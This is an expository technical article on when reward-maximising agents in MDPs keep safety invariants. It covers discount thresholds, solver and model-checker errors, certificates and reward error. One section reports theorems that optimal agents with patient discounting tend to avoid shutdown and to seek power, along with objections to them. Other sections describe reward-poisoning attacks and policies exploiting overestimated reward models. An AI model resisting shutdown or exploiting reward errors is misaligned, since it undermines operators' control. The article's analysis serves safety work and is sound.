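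A designer could find out whether a very patient agent's best policy keeps the invariant by solving the MDP at any γ above the threshold, but would need to know how close to 1 the threshold can be. The number of states alone does not limit this, because the construction with alternating policies can place the last switch anywhere below 1. The bounds therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and that transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M for some whole number M.

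The strongest known bound comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. They state it for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. In an MDP with n states, the interest rate at the Blackwell threshold satisfies

1/ρ ≤ 4 · W · M^(n−1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where the last factor is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects (rounded down), and is less than 2^(n+1). The bound also holds for two-player games in which the players control different states. Since 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + 1/ρ, it limits the horizon 1/(1 − γ) that an agent needs before its best policy settles.

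The proof only needs to compare policies that differ in one state, because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in some single state. Each comparison gives a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients, and the threshold is a positive root of one of these polynomials. By a bound due to Cauchy, such a root is at least 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient. Allamigeon and colleagues show that H is at most half the right-hand side of the formula above.

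For the courier, n = 2, W = 10 and M = 1, so 1/ρ is at most 120 and the threshold is at most 0.992. The true threshold is 0.9. Subtracting 5 from every reward halves W without changing the best policy, which lowers the bound to 0.984. The 2023 bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik, which compares all pairs of policies and uses a more general fact about roots, gives a horizon of up to about 25 billion steps for the same problem.

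### How patient an agent may have to be

The new bound also becomes very large with more states and some randomness. For 20 states, rewards up to 10 and coin-flip transitions (M = 2), it allows a horizon of about seven trillion steps. Allamigeon and colleagues show with a simple example that much of this growth is unavoidable.

An agent starts at one end of a corridor. Waiting there gives a reward of 0, while trying to move to the next room gives a reward of −(2W − 1) and succeeds with probability 1/M. Each further move also succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. The last room gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Reaching it takes n − 1 successes in a row, so leaving the start is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon is at least roughly (2W − 1)M^(n−1) steps. With n = 20 states, W = 10 and M = 2, that is about ten million steps. The bound therefore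 needs both the factor M^(n−1) and growth in proportion to W. Whether the remaining factor is necessary is an open problem.

Suppose the corridor is off limits. With 11 rooms, a penalty of 1 and M = 2, the best policy at γ = 0.999 is to wait, so the design passes the check, but at γ = 0.9991 the best policy is to accept the penalty and go in. You would not find this switch by trying a few ordinary discount factors.

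Earlier hard examples had horizons growing like 2^(n/3). Allamigeon and colleagues describe a 2013 example by Boros and colleagues in which only one state involves chance. Another, by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan in 2025, has n + 7 states, rewards of 0 and 1, and a small transition probability δ. Its threshold horizon is at least δ · 2^(n/3), or about 260,000 steps for 67 states and δ = 1/4.

When every transition is certain, M equals 1 and the exponential factor M^(n−1) disappears. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues obtain an upper bound on 1/ρ that grows like exp(c√n log n), where c is a constant. In their hardest deterministic examples, 1/ρ grows like exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c′ is another constant, so the worst-case growth lies between these two rates.

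An agent needs much less patience to maximise average reward, the long-run reward per step. For deterministic games, Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that every discount-optimal policy with a horizon beyond 8Wn³ also has the best possible average. With 100 states and W = 10, this horizon is 80 million steps. The new formula lowers it to about 6.7 million. But a policy with the best average may still break the invariant, because events that happen only finitely often don't change the average. If crossing the yard lost the courier one delivery and the job then continued, a courier who crossed once would have the same average as one who never did.

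Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a planner with an exact model can compute a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, even when γ must be extremely close to 1. It can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, whose running time depends on the number of digits in 1 − γ. A learner that works from samples lacks this advantage, since the number of samples in the general guarantee grows with the cube of the horizon. Translations of logical rules into reward also need γ close enough to 1, so they run into the same difficulty.

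### Near-optimal policies above the threshold

The threshold applies only to exactly optimal policies. Slightly suboptimal policies can still break the invariant when γ is above it, as the courier at γ = 0.901 shows. Raising γ far above the threshold doesn't reliably help, because the safety gap can grow, stay the same or shrink as γ approaches 1.

In the original example, Δ grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a courier who cuts through the yard loses all future deliveries. If the courier loses only one delivery and then continues the job, Δ is 1 at every discount factor. The best value still grows like 1/(1 − γ), so a policy must be within 1 per cent of the best value at γ = 0.99, and within 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999, to be safe under the statewise theorem.

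The difference in value between the best route and one that breaks the invariant can shrink as γ approaches 1. Suppose the courier has one last parcel. The street route gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the route through the yard gives the same reward a step later. The street route is better for every γ below 1, so the Blackwell threshold is zero. But taking the yard route loses only 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.999 a policy within 0.001 of optimal may go through the yard.

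A higher γ postpones the violations that a start-state guarantee permits. At γ = 0.99, a courier within 0.1 of optimal can deliver 677 times and then cut through. At γ = 0.999, where the optimal value is 1,000, a courier with the same shortfall must make about 9,200 deliveries before cutting through, but it still breaks the rule with probability 1.

### When patience favours the unsafe policy

For the courier with two gates, every Blackwell-optimal policy enters the yard. Raising γ beyond the threshold guarantees that the best policy is unsafe. The same can happen with the much more important rule that an agent must not prevent its operators from shutting it down.

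Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They define "most" by taking any reward function, considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and counting how many rearrangements favour each behaviour. They represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave.

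Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or enter a corridor leading to 99 rooms, in any of which it can stay. Each state, including shutdown, gives a different reward per step, and these rewards can be rearranged among the states. When the discount factor γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and shutdown gives more reward than the corridor in half of the rearrangements. When γ is close enough to 1, only the state where the agent ends up matters, and shutdown is the best of the 100 possible endings in 1 out of 100 rearrangements.

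Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that maximise average reward. If a rearrangement of the rewards makes shutdown the best ending, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another place where the agent can stay gives a rearrangement that doesn't. Shutdown is therefore best in at most half of the rearrangements, and usually in far fewer when the agent has many other places to stay. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

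The theorem concerns average reward, but for any single reward function it also applies to discounted reward when γ is above that function's Blackwell threshold. Above the threshold, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward. So if all average-optimal policies avoid shutdown, all discount-optimal policies above the threshold do too. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the reward function. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

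Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems are little help in predicting how real agents will behave. One objection uses a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. Counting rearrangements now favours Dreamland. In the corridor example, a Dreamland with 901 states where the agent could stay would contain the best ending in about 90% of rearrangements. If agents would in fact tend to choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because a capable agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting rearrangements was not a good way to predict shutdown avoidance either.

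Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own reward function, not a rearrangement of it. Training doesn't pick rewards by shuffling them among states, so the share of rearrangements that favour a behaviour is not the probability that a trained agent will show it. A further objection is that avoiding shutdown falls well short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity, which the larger argument about AI risk requires.

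These objections are convincing reasons not to treat the count as a forecast, but they don't affect the theorem. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objections when they note that designers try to specify good rewards. A designer with a particular reward function doesn't need the count, because solving the MDP at the intended γ shows whether the best policy avoids shutdown. But the designer cannot assume that a more patient agent would be safer.

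### Checking at one discount factor and training at another

Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that engineers sometimes treat γ as only a technical setting and adjust it to make learning more stable. A designer might therefore prove safety at γ = 0.99 while the learner trains at 0.98. How much value can the learner's policy lose when evaluated at γ = 0.99?

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write γ′ for the learner's smaller discount factor. Moving from γ′ to γ raises the weight of the reward at step t from γ′^t to γ^t. Summed over all steps, this raises any policy's value by at most

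D = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′).

Let π′ be optimal for γ′. The best value at γ is at most D above the best value at γ′, which π′ attains. Because rewards are nonnegative, π′ is worth at least as much at γ as at γ′. So at the designer's discount factor, γ, the value of π′ is at most D below the best value in every state. The same bound, with the sign of D reversed, holds when the learner uses the larger discount factor.

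For discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 100 − 50 = 50, half of the largest possible value. The courier's rewards go up to 10, so its bound is 500, five times what the best courier earns. The actual loss is zero, since delivering forever is optimal at both discount factors. The bound proves the courier safe at γ = 0.99 only if it is below Δ = 90, which requires training at γ′ above 0.989, although any γ′ above 0.9 would keep it safe.

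In other problems the loss comes close to the bound. Suppose the courier must choose between a contract that goes through the yard and gives a reward of 1 per step for 35 steps, then nothing, and one that keeps to the street and gives nothing for 35 steps, then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.98 the yard contract is worth 25.3 and the street contract 24.7, so the learner's best policy breaks the rule. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 29.7 and 70.3, so the designer's check passes with a gap of more than 40 even though the learner's best policy is unsafe. A general bound much below 50 is therefore impossible, and the designer should repeat the check at the discount factor used in training.

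### A threshold for a restricted set of policies

Some designers discount rewards to make an agent finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question. A correct answer earns γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The aim is to make the model reason more briefly without becoming less accurate.

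Whether the best policy keeps the invariant depends on whether the discount factor γ is above a threshold. Suppose one policy answers 90% of questions correctly with 200 tokens of reasoning, and another answers 89% correctly with 100. The longer one earns more discounted reward only if γ^100 exceeds 0.89/0.90, so γ must be above about 0.99989. With a lower γ, the best policy gives up accuracy to use fewer tokens.

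A language model cannot represent every possible policy, so the usual theory, which compares all of them, doesn't apply directly. Ayoub and colleagues restrict the comparison to a fixed, finite set of policies and rank them by their average value over the questions. The reasoning with polynomials still works. Each value is a polynomial in γ because responses have a maximum length, and finitely many policies have finitely many crossing points. So a Blackwell threshold exists for the set. Close to γ = 1, a policy that succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it succeeds is worth approximately

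p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

When the discount factor is above the threshold, the best policies in the set are those with the highest accuracy and, among those, the shortest successful responses.

Ayoub and colleagues search for the lowest γ that doesn't reduce training accuracy, rather than calculating the threshold for their models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average response fell from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, its average response fell from 491 to 385 tokens, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. With another model, lowering γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy, as expected below a threshold. Accuracy stayed nearly the same partly because they chose γ to preserve it, and this doesn't show that the trained models were optimal within any set of policies.

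Discounting also affected a formatting rule. The models had to mark their answers with tags so that a program could grade them. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, the models sometimes left out the tags or dropped zeros from long numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The researchers solved this by discounting only the reasoning tokens and giving the full reward for correct formatting.

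## Can early stopping or rounding in the solver turn a safe policy into an unsafe one?

Like a learner, the solver in the standard check can stop short of the optimum. It usually runs value iteration, which reaches V* only in the limit, so a program has to stop it at some point and derive a policy from slightly wrong values. If the safety gap Δ is small, that policy can take an unsafe action that no optimal policy takes. Model checkers often use value iteration without discounting to compute violation probabilities, and the usual stopping rule can then give a badly wrong probability.

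### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Value iteration works as follows.

1. Give every state a starting value, usually zero.
2. For every state and action, add the immediate reward to γ times the expected current value of the next state.
3. Replace each state's value by the largest of these sums. One pass over all states is a sweep.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose the action with the largest sum in each state. This is the greedy policy for the final values.

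If the solver starts with all values at zero, the value after n sweeps is the most reward the agent can expect in its next n steps. The greedy policy therefore ignores everything that happens later.

With discounting, the size of the last change shows how far the values can still be from V*. Suppose the last sweep changed no value by more than c. The next sweep changes no value by more than γc, the one after by no more than γ²c, and so on, so all further sweeps together move a value by at most γc/(1 − γ). The same argument shows that the greedy policy's true value also lies within γc/(1 − γ) of the computed values. The policy's loss is then at most 2γc/(1 − γ) in every state. To guarantee a statewise ε-optimal policy, the solver can stop as soon as

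c ≤ ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

### A choice that the solver gets wrong

Suppose the courier makes a single choice at γ = 0.99. The street job gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on every step after that, so its value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Cutting through the yard gives a single immediate reward of 98 and ends the job. The best policy takes the street job, and Δ is 99 − 98 = 1.

After n sweeps from zero, the street job appears to be worth only 99(1 − 0.99^n), while the lump sum has its full value from the first sweep.

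| Sweeps | Apparent value of the street job | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8 | Yard |
| 368 | 96.5 | Yard |
| 457 | 97.998 | Yard |
| 458 | 98.008 | Street |

With a tolerance of ε = 5, the solver stops when the change between sweeps falls below about 0.025, which first happens at sweep 368. It then returns the policy that cuts through the yard. This policy loses 1, which is within the tolerance of 5, so the solver's guarantee still holds, but the policy breaks the rule on its first step.

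Setting the solver's tolerance ε below Δ prevents this, because any deterministic policy that is ε-optimal in every state is then safe. With ε just below 1, the solver runs for at least 528 sweeps, well past the point where the greedy choice becomes safe. With a lump sum of 98.9, Δ is 0.1 and the greedy choice becomes safe only after 687 sweeps, but a solver with ε = 5 still stops at sweep 368. Each tenfold cut in Δ delays the switch to the safe choice by about 229 sweeps.

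The error can also hide an unsafe optimum. Suppose instead that the lump sum of 98 comes from a safe job and the steady income worth 99 comes from working in the yard, which breaks the rule. The solver stops early and returns the safe job, and the model checker correctly reports that this policy keeps the rule. The designer can safely deploy that exact policy, but would be wrong to conclude that the reward is safe to give to a learner, because a learner that trains for long enough will learn to work in the yard.

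### How many sweeps are enough?

The example is a small version of a construction in Feinberg and Huang's *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013). Their model has three states and a lump sum of γ/(1 − γ) · (1 − e^(−M)), for a freely chosen number M. Value iteration needs more than M/(−ln γ) sweeps to find the optimal action. Setting M = ln 99 gives the lump sum of 98 and the 457 sweeps above. Because M has no upper limit, the number of states and actions does not limit how many sweeps may be needed to find an exactly optimal policy.

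The number of digits in the rewards matters. Feinberg and Huang cite an upper bound by Tseng that grows with the problem's size, the number of bits needed to write it down, and 1/(1 − γ). They also contrast value iteration with policy iteration, which computes the full value of the current policy before looking for better actions. In the example, policy iteration computes that the street pays 100 from the second step on, so it switches to the street job in its first improvement, however close the lump sum is to 99.

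An ε-optimal policy is easier to reach. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, use a stopping rule based on the difference between the largest and smallest change in a sweep. Starting from zero, their rule stops after at most

ln( R / ((1 − γ)ε) ) / (−ln γ)

sweeps, rounded up. To find R, take the best immediate reward in each state and subtract the smallest of these from the largest. In the example R is 98, so the bound for ε = 5 is 755 sweeps, and it would be the same with a million states. The rule actually stops after 299 sweeps, even earlier than the first rule, and also returns the yard.

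Setting ε just below the gap Δ bounds the number of sweeps needed for a safe policy at about 915 when Δ is 1 and about 1,145 when Δ is 0.1. The designer does not know Δ in advance, but the solver can bound it during the run. After n sweeps, the values in the example are at most 100 × 0.99^n too low and never too high. From sweep 527 on, the highest value these limits allow for the yard is below the lowest they allow for the street. Between sweeps 458 and 526, the greedy choice is already right, but these limits do not yet prove it.

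### When the values are wrong for other reasons

Values can be wrong for reasons other than early stopping, for example because a neural network approximates them. If every value is within δ of V*, the greedy policy loses at most

2γδ/(1 − γ)

in any state, as Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved by tightening an earlier bound of Bertsekas. Their proof looks at the state where the policy loses most. The greedy action appears at least as good there as an optimal one. Each action's apparent value is off by at most γδ, so the greedy action is truly worse by at most 2γδ. The policy may make such a mistake again at every later step, and adding up the discounted mistakes gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

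For safety, the intermediate step is more useful than the final bound. A greedy policy can choose an unsafe action only if that action loses at most 2γδ in value, so the policy keeps the invariant whenever 2γδ is below Δ. For the original courier, Δ is 90. If its values are wrong by up to δ = 1, the bound on the total loss is 198, which is useless because the best possible value is 100. But no single mistake can lose more than 1.98, which is well below 90, so the greedy courier is safe.

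For Q-learning, Singh and Yee show that the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) when the estimates are within δ of Q*. The corresponding condition for safety is 2δ < Δ. They warn that a small loss "need not always correspond to the intuitive notion" of nearly succeeding at the task. If the only aim is to reach a goal, a low discount factor can give a policy that never reaches it almost the same value as one that does.

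Rounding puts a lower limit on δ. Double-precision numbers just below 100 are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart. If a sweep would raise a value by less than half that distance, rounding can leave the value unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the street's value can therefore stall about 7 × 10⁻¹³ short of 100. If the gap is smaller than that, further sweeps may never raise the street's computed value above the yard's. Most designs have much larger gaps, so with discounting, stopping too early is the more common danger.

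### Why the usual rule fails for violation probabilities

Value iteration can compute the violation probability even though it has no discount factor. The forbidden state keeps the value 1, all others start at 0, and each sweep replaces their values with the expected value of the next state. After n sweeps, a state's value is the probability of a violation within n steps. But without discounting, the changes between sweeps need not shrink by a fixed factor, so a sweep that changes the values only slightly can still leave them well below the true probabilities.

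Suppose that on every step a courier has a 1 in 10 million chance of entering the yard and the same chance of retiring safely. The true violation probability is 1/2. The solver's first sweep raises its estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. If it stops when the change is below 10⁻⁶, it stops after that sweep and returns 10⁻⁷. If it stops when the change divided by the current estimate is below 10⁻⁶, it does better, but still returns only about 8%.

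*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) drew attention to this problem with an example that needs only coin flips, not tiny transition probabilities. A process starts between two corridors. Each step forward succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failure sends the process back to the start. By symmetry, it reaches each end with probability 1/2. If each end is 20 steps away, the estimate of this probability at the start stays at zero for 19 sweeps and then rises to 2⁻²⁰, which is below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

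In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues ran existing model checkers on a 41-state version. The correct answer is 0.5, but MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.194. The paper also reports inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

This problem does not arise for a strict invariant once the policy is fixed, because a graph search is enough to check whether the policy satisfies the invariant. Numerical values matter when the designer tolerates some risk, for example a violation probability below 1%.

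### A wrong policy or a wrong probability

A solver can return the wrong policy, or it can compute the wrong violation probability for the right policy. Recalculating the probability accurately fixes only the latter error. If the solver returned the wrong policy, the new probability is accurate for a policy that the designer did not mean to check.

*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that produces both errors. In every state of the two corridors, it adds a "jump" action that leads to either end with probability 1/2. Suppose one end is forbidden. Depending on the policy, the probability of a violation ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. With corridors of length 20, ordinary value iteration in the model checkers Storm and mcsta gave a minimum of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500. An agent that jumps immediately has a violation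 probability of 0.500, so the solvers had not found the most dangerous policy. The false minimum would lead a designer who accepts up to 30% to approve a requirement that no policy can meet.

Policy iteration is exact in theory, but it can fail in a similar way if it evaluates each policy only approximately. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions. In terms of violations, action a leads to a 10% chance of a violation. Action b leads to a violation or a safe end, each with probability d/2, and otherwise back to the same choice. An agent that always picks b has a 50% chance of a violation, but picking b once and then a raises the chance from 10% by only 0.4d. If the evaluation can be wrong by ε and d is less than 2.5ε, the error can hide this increase. A search for the worst case may then stop at 10%, even though every evaluation was accurate to within ε.

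### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration as a remedy. It runs value iteration from 0 and from 1 at the same time. The true probability always lies between the two resulting values, so the program can stop when they are within ε of each other.

Interval iteration first merges any group of states in which the agent can stay forever, called an end component. Without this step, the upper values may never converge. Suppose the courier can wait. When the solver looks for the highest violation probability, the value of waiting is the current value of the same state, so an upper value of 1 stays at 1 in every sweep.

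Interval iteration can be slow. For the courier with two chances of 1 in 10 million, the bounds take about 69 million sweeps to come within 10⁻⁶ of each other. Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary method, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess. Sound value iteration obtains both bounds from a single run by tracking the probability that the outcome is still undecided. Solvers can also calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors but takes longer.

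Hartmanns and colleagues tested these methods on 80 problems and had reference answers for 71 of them. They counted a result as wrong if its relative error was above 10⁻³, although they ran ordinary value iteration with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Wrong results in Storm | Wrong results in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
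| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

In mcsta, the methods with a proof of correctness mostly did worse than the one without. The researchers attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components. An exact version of value iteration made no errors but solved only 25 problems within the 15-minute limit, while interval iteration and optimistic value iteration in Storm each solved 77.

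Linear programming, which is also exact in theory, was not fully reliable either. With its default settings in Storm, Gurobi, the fastest of the linear programming solvers, gave 47 correct answers, one wrong answer, and no result in the remaining 32 cases. In a separate run, loosening its tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ raised the number of wrong answers from zero to nine. In the example with corridors and jumps, every tolerance tested failed once the corridors were long enough.

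### Checking the program or checking its answer

A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the code that implements it. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the code for interval iteration. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to connect the definition of an MDP to low-level code that runs on ordinary floating-point numbers. The code always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot push the true probability out of it. They built the code into mcsta and found its speed competitive with existing tools. They also report that the original published pseudocode for another algorithm, sound value iteration, has an omission that affects one of 78 standard benchmark models.

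Another approach is to check each answer instead of trusting the solver. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues have the solver output a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can verify. To prove an upper bound on the highest violation probability, the certificate assigns each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, with 1 for the forbidden state. The checker confirms that no action in s leads to an average x above x(s), so the expected x never rises during a run under any policy. Since x is 1 after a violation, the probability of a violation from s is at most x(s).

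For the courier with two small chances, the check takes one line. The claim that the violation probability is at most 0.500001 is correct if

10⁻⁷ × 1 + (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.500001 ≤ 0.500001,

which is true. The two sides differ by only 2 × 10⁻¹³, which shows why the checker uses exact fractions.

Lower bounds need more than the reversed inequality. With that alone, a certificate could assign the value 1 to a courier who can wait forever, because waiting leaves the value unchanged, even though it never leads to the yard. The certificate therefore also includes a distance for each state to show that the process can move towards the forbidden state. For the highest violation probability, only actions that don't lower x on average count towards this distance.

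Chatterjee and colleagues proved their conditions correct in Isabelle/HOL and produced a verified checker. They added certificates to Storm and used them to confirm the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Checking the certificates also helped them find bugs in their own code.

### What a certificate proves about a policy

The safety guarantee a certificate gives depends on which probability it bounds. An upper bound on the highest violation probability holds for every policy, including randomised and near-optimal ones. But if the courier is free to enter the yard, that probability is 1, so the bound is useful only after the designer has removed or restricted the unsafe actions.

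An upper bound on the lowest violation probability proves that some policy is at least that safe, but not that the solver or a learner will return it. A designer can instead fix the policy and certify the violation probability of the resulting Markov chain. This proves that the policy is safe in the model, but does not prove that policies close to it are safe. For example, even a perfect certificate for the courier who always delivers does not cover the courier who takes a small risk at every step.

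A certificate of the reward is even weaker evidence. In the example with the lump sum, a certificate could prove that the best value lies between 97 and 100. The safe policy earns 99 and the unsafe one earns 98, so this range doesn't distinguish them. To prove that every optimal policy avoids the yard, the certificate has to bound the value of each action, and the yard's upper bound has to be below the street's lower bound.

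## How large an error in the reward or the environment model can a safe policy survive?

A certificate applies to a model with one set of rewards and transition probabilities, but the agent may face slightly different ones. The designer may have revised a reward after the check, a neural network may have learned the reward from human ratings, or deliveries may fail more often than the model assumes. An agent that is optimal for a slightly wrong model is nearly optimal for the right one, so the results on near-optimal policies also show how much error a safe design can tolerate.

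### From a wrong reward to a near-optimal policy

Suppose the designer checks one reward function and the agent trains on another, and the two differ by at most η for any state and action. Switching from one reward to the other then changes the value of any fixed policy by at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Let π be the checked optimum and π′ the policy that is optimal for the training reward. Switching from the checked reward to the training reward lowers the value of π by at most η/(1 − γ). Under the training reward, π′ is at least as good as π. Switching back lowers the value of π′ by at most another η/(1 − γ). So under the checked reward, the value of π′ is at most 2η/(1 − γ) below that of π in every state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same argument for errors in the transition probabilities.

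A deterministic policy that loses less than the safety gap Δ in every state takes no unsafe action. The training reward therefore leaves every optimal policy safe as long as

η < Δ(1 − γ)/2.

For the courier at γ = 0.99, Δ is 90 and the limit is 0.45. Whether an error of that size would make the courier cut through the yard depends on which rewards can be wrong. If the faulty reward is 1 − η for each delivery, 10 + η for cutting through the yard, and still zero after the job ends, then delivering forever is worth 100(1 − η) and the two options tie at η = 90/101, or about 0.89. If the reward for each step after the job ends is η instead of zero, cutting through is worth 10 + 100η and the tie comes at exactly 0.45, so no general bound can be better.

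Training error counts against the same allowance as reward error. A learner that stops ε short of the optimum for the wrong reward loses up to ε + 2η/(1 − γ) under the checked reward. With η = 0.2, reward error can use up to 40 of the courier's allowance of 90, which leaves 50 for training error.

These bounds hold even for errors that change during training. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study Q-learning when an attacker alters each reward by up to η. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size suitably, its estimates eventually stay within η/(1 − γ) of Q*. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it settles on the optimal policy if η is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions in any state. A policy can stay safe under larger errors than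 that. If the courier can also wait for a step, which loses 1, their condition allows errors of only 0.005. With larger errors the courier may learn to waste time, but its greedy policy still stays out of the yard for any η below 0.45.

### Small errors that persist

The limit can be very small when breaking the rule loses little reward. In the version of the example where crossing the yard loses one delivery and the job then continues, Δ is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound allows errors of only 0.005.

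Whether such a small error matters depends on how the reward represents the past. If one number sets the reward for a delivery before and after the violation, an error in it affects both equally, and the courier starts crossing the yard only when η reaches 0.5. A reward machine that records the violation can have separate numbers for the two cases. If the reward is 0.995 for a delivery before the violation, 1.005 for one after it, and 0.005 for crossing, then keeping the rule and breaking it are both worth 99.5. Over enough deliveries, the one per cent difference makes up for the delivery lost by crossing.

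A designer who knows something about the form of the errors can use a more specific test. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives one for tasks of fixed length in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The test is whether different weights, within a size limit, could make a chosen target policy strictly better than the alternatives without changing the rewards along that policy's own path. A convex quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, finds the largest possible margin over the alternatives. If that margin is zero or negative, there is at least one standard learning algorithm, with no special defences, that small changes to the rewards can't steer to the target policy.

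To apply this to safety, the designer would make an unsafe policy the target. There may be many unsafe policies, and those that visit different states need separate tests. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also fit approximate features to more complex environments. Their predictions there matched how hard the rewards were to manipulate, but the guarantee covers only the approximation.

### Changing one number in a reward machine

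Revising a reward machine often means changing only one number. The general bound is then too strict, because it allows for every reward being wrong at once in the most harmful direction.

Suppose the designer changes one reward by c. A policy's value changes by c times the expected discounted number of times it collects that reward. Let K be the largest such number that any policy can achieve from a state where the rule can still be kept. Between any two policies, the change can shift the comparison by at most |c|K, so the new optimal policies are all safe if

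|c| < Δ/K.

The designer can compute K with the same solver by setting the chosen reward to 1 and all others to 0. For the courier at γ = 0.99, the condition gives the exact switching point for each number in the machine.

| Reward changed | K | Safe if the change is below | Where the best policy switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, on duty | 100 | 0.9 | Reward falls from 1 to 0.1 |
| Yard, on duty | 1 | 90 | Reward rises from 10 to 100 |
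| Any step, off duty | 99 | 0.91 | Reward rises from 0 to 0.91 |

Of the three numbers, the reward for the forbidden event can change the most before the policy becomes unsafe, because the courier can collect it only once. A designer who checks only that reward could miss a much smaller change to the delivery reward or to what happens after the job ends. The margins also depend on γ. At γ = 0.901, where Δ is only 0.10, lowering the delivery reward from 1 to 0.99 is enough to produce a tie.

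For a small model, rerunning the whole check is easier and more reliable than using any of these bounds. The bounds help when the designer wants to know in advance which numbers need care. They don't cover revisions that add a machine state or make an event lead to a different state, because those revisions change the transitions of the product MDP.

### Rewards learned from data

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Developers of language models often collect human ratings or comparisons of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The bound above depends on the reward model's largest error, but developers usually measure its average error on a set of examples.

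A reward model's average error can be tiny while its largest error is disastrous. Suppose the model predicts the reward for every delivery perfectly but gives the yard a reward of 101 instead of 10. If one example in a million involves the yard, the average error is less than 0.0001. The best policy for the learned reward still cuts through the yard on the first step and loses 90.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a shift between two distributions. The reward model learns from one set of answers and optimisation then produces another, so accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. Optimisation also favours answers with high predicted rewards, so it is likely to find ones whose reward the model overestimates.

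The loss that a given average error allows depends on the data. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one-step decisions, in which an algorithm sees a context, such as a question, and chooses an action. They show that a limit on the mean squared error also limits the loss, provided the data cover the relevant actions. Such a limit is on the order of √(Cm), where m is the mean squared error and C grows as the coverage gets worse. In the courier example, C is a million and m is about 0.0083, which gives 91, the size of the error at the yard. Halving this limit would require cutting the mean squared error to a quarter or collecting four times as many examples of the yard.

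A large average error can also be harmless. If a reward model overrates every answer to one question by the same amount, it still ranks those answers correctly. Lee and colleagues prove that learning from differences between two answers to the same question removes this kind of error, although for linear models it can make the estimates noisier.

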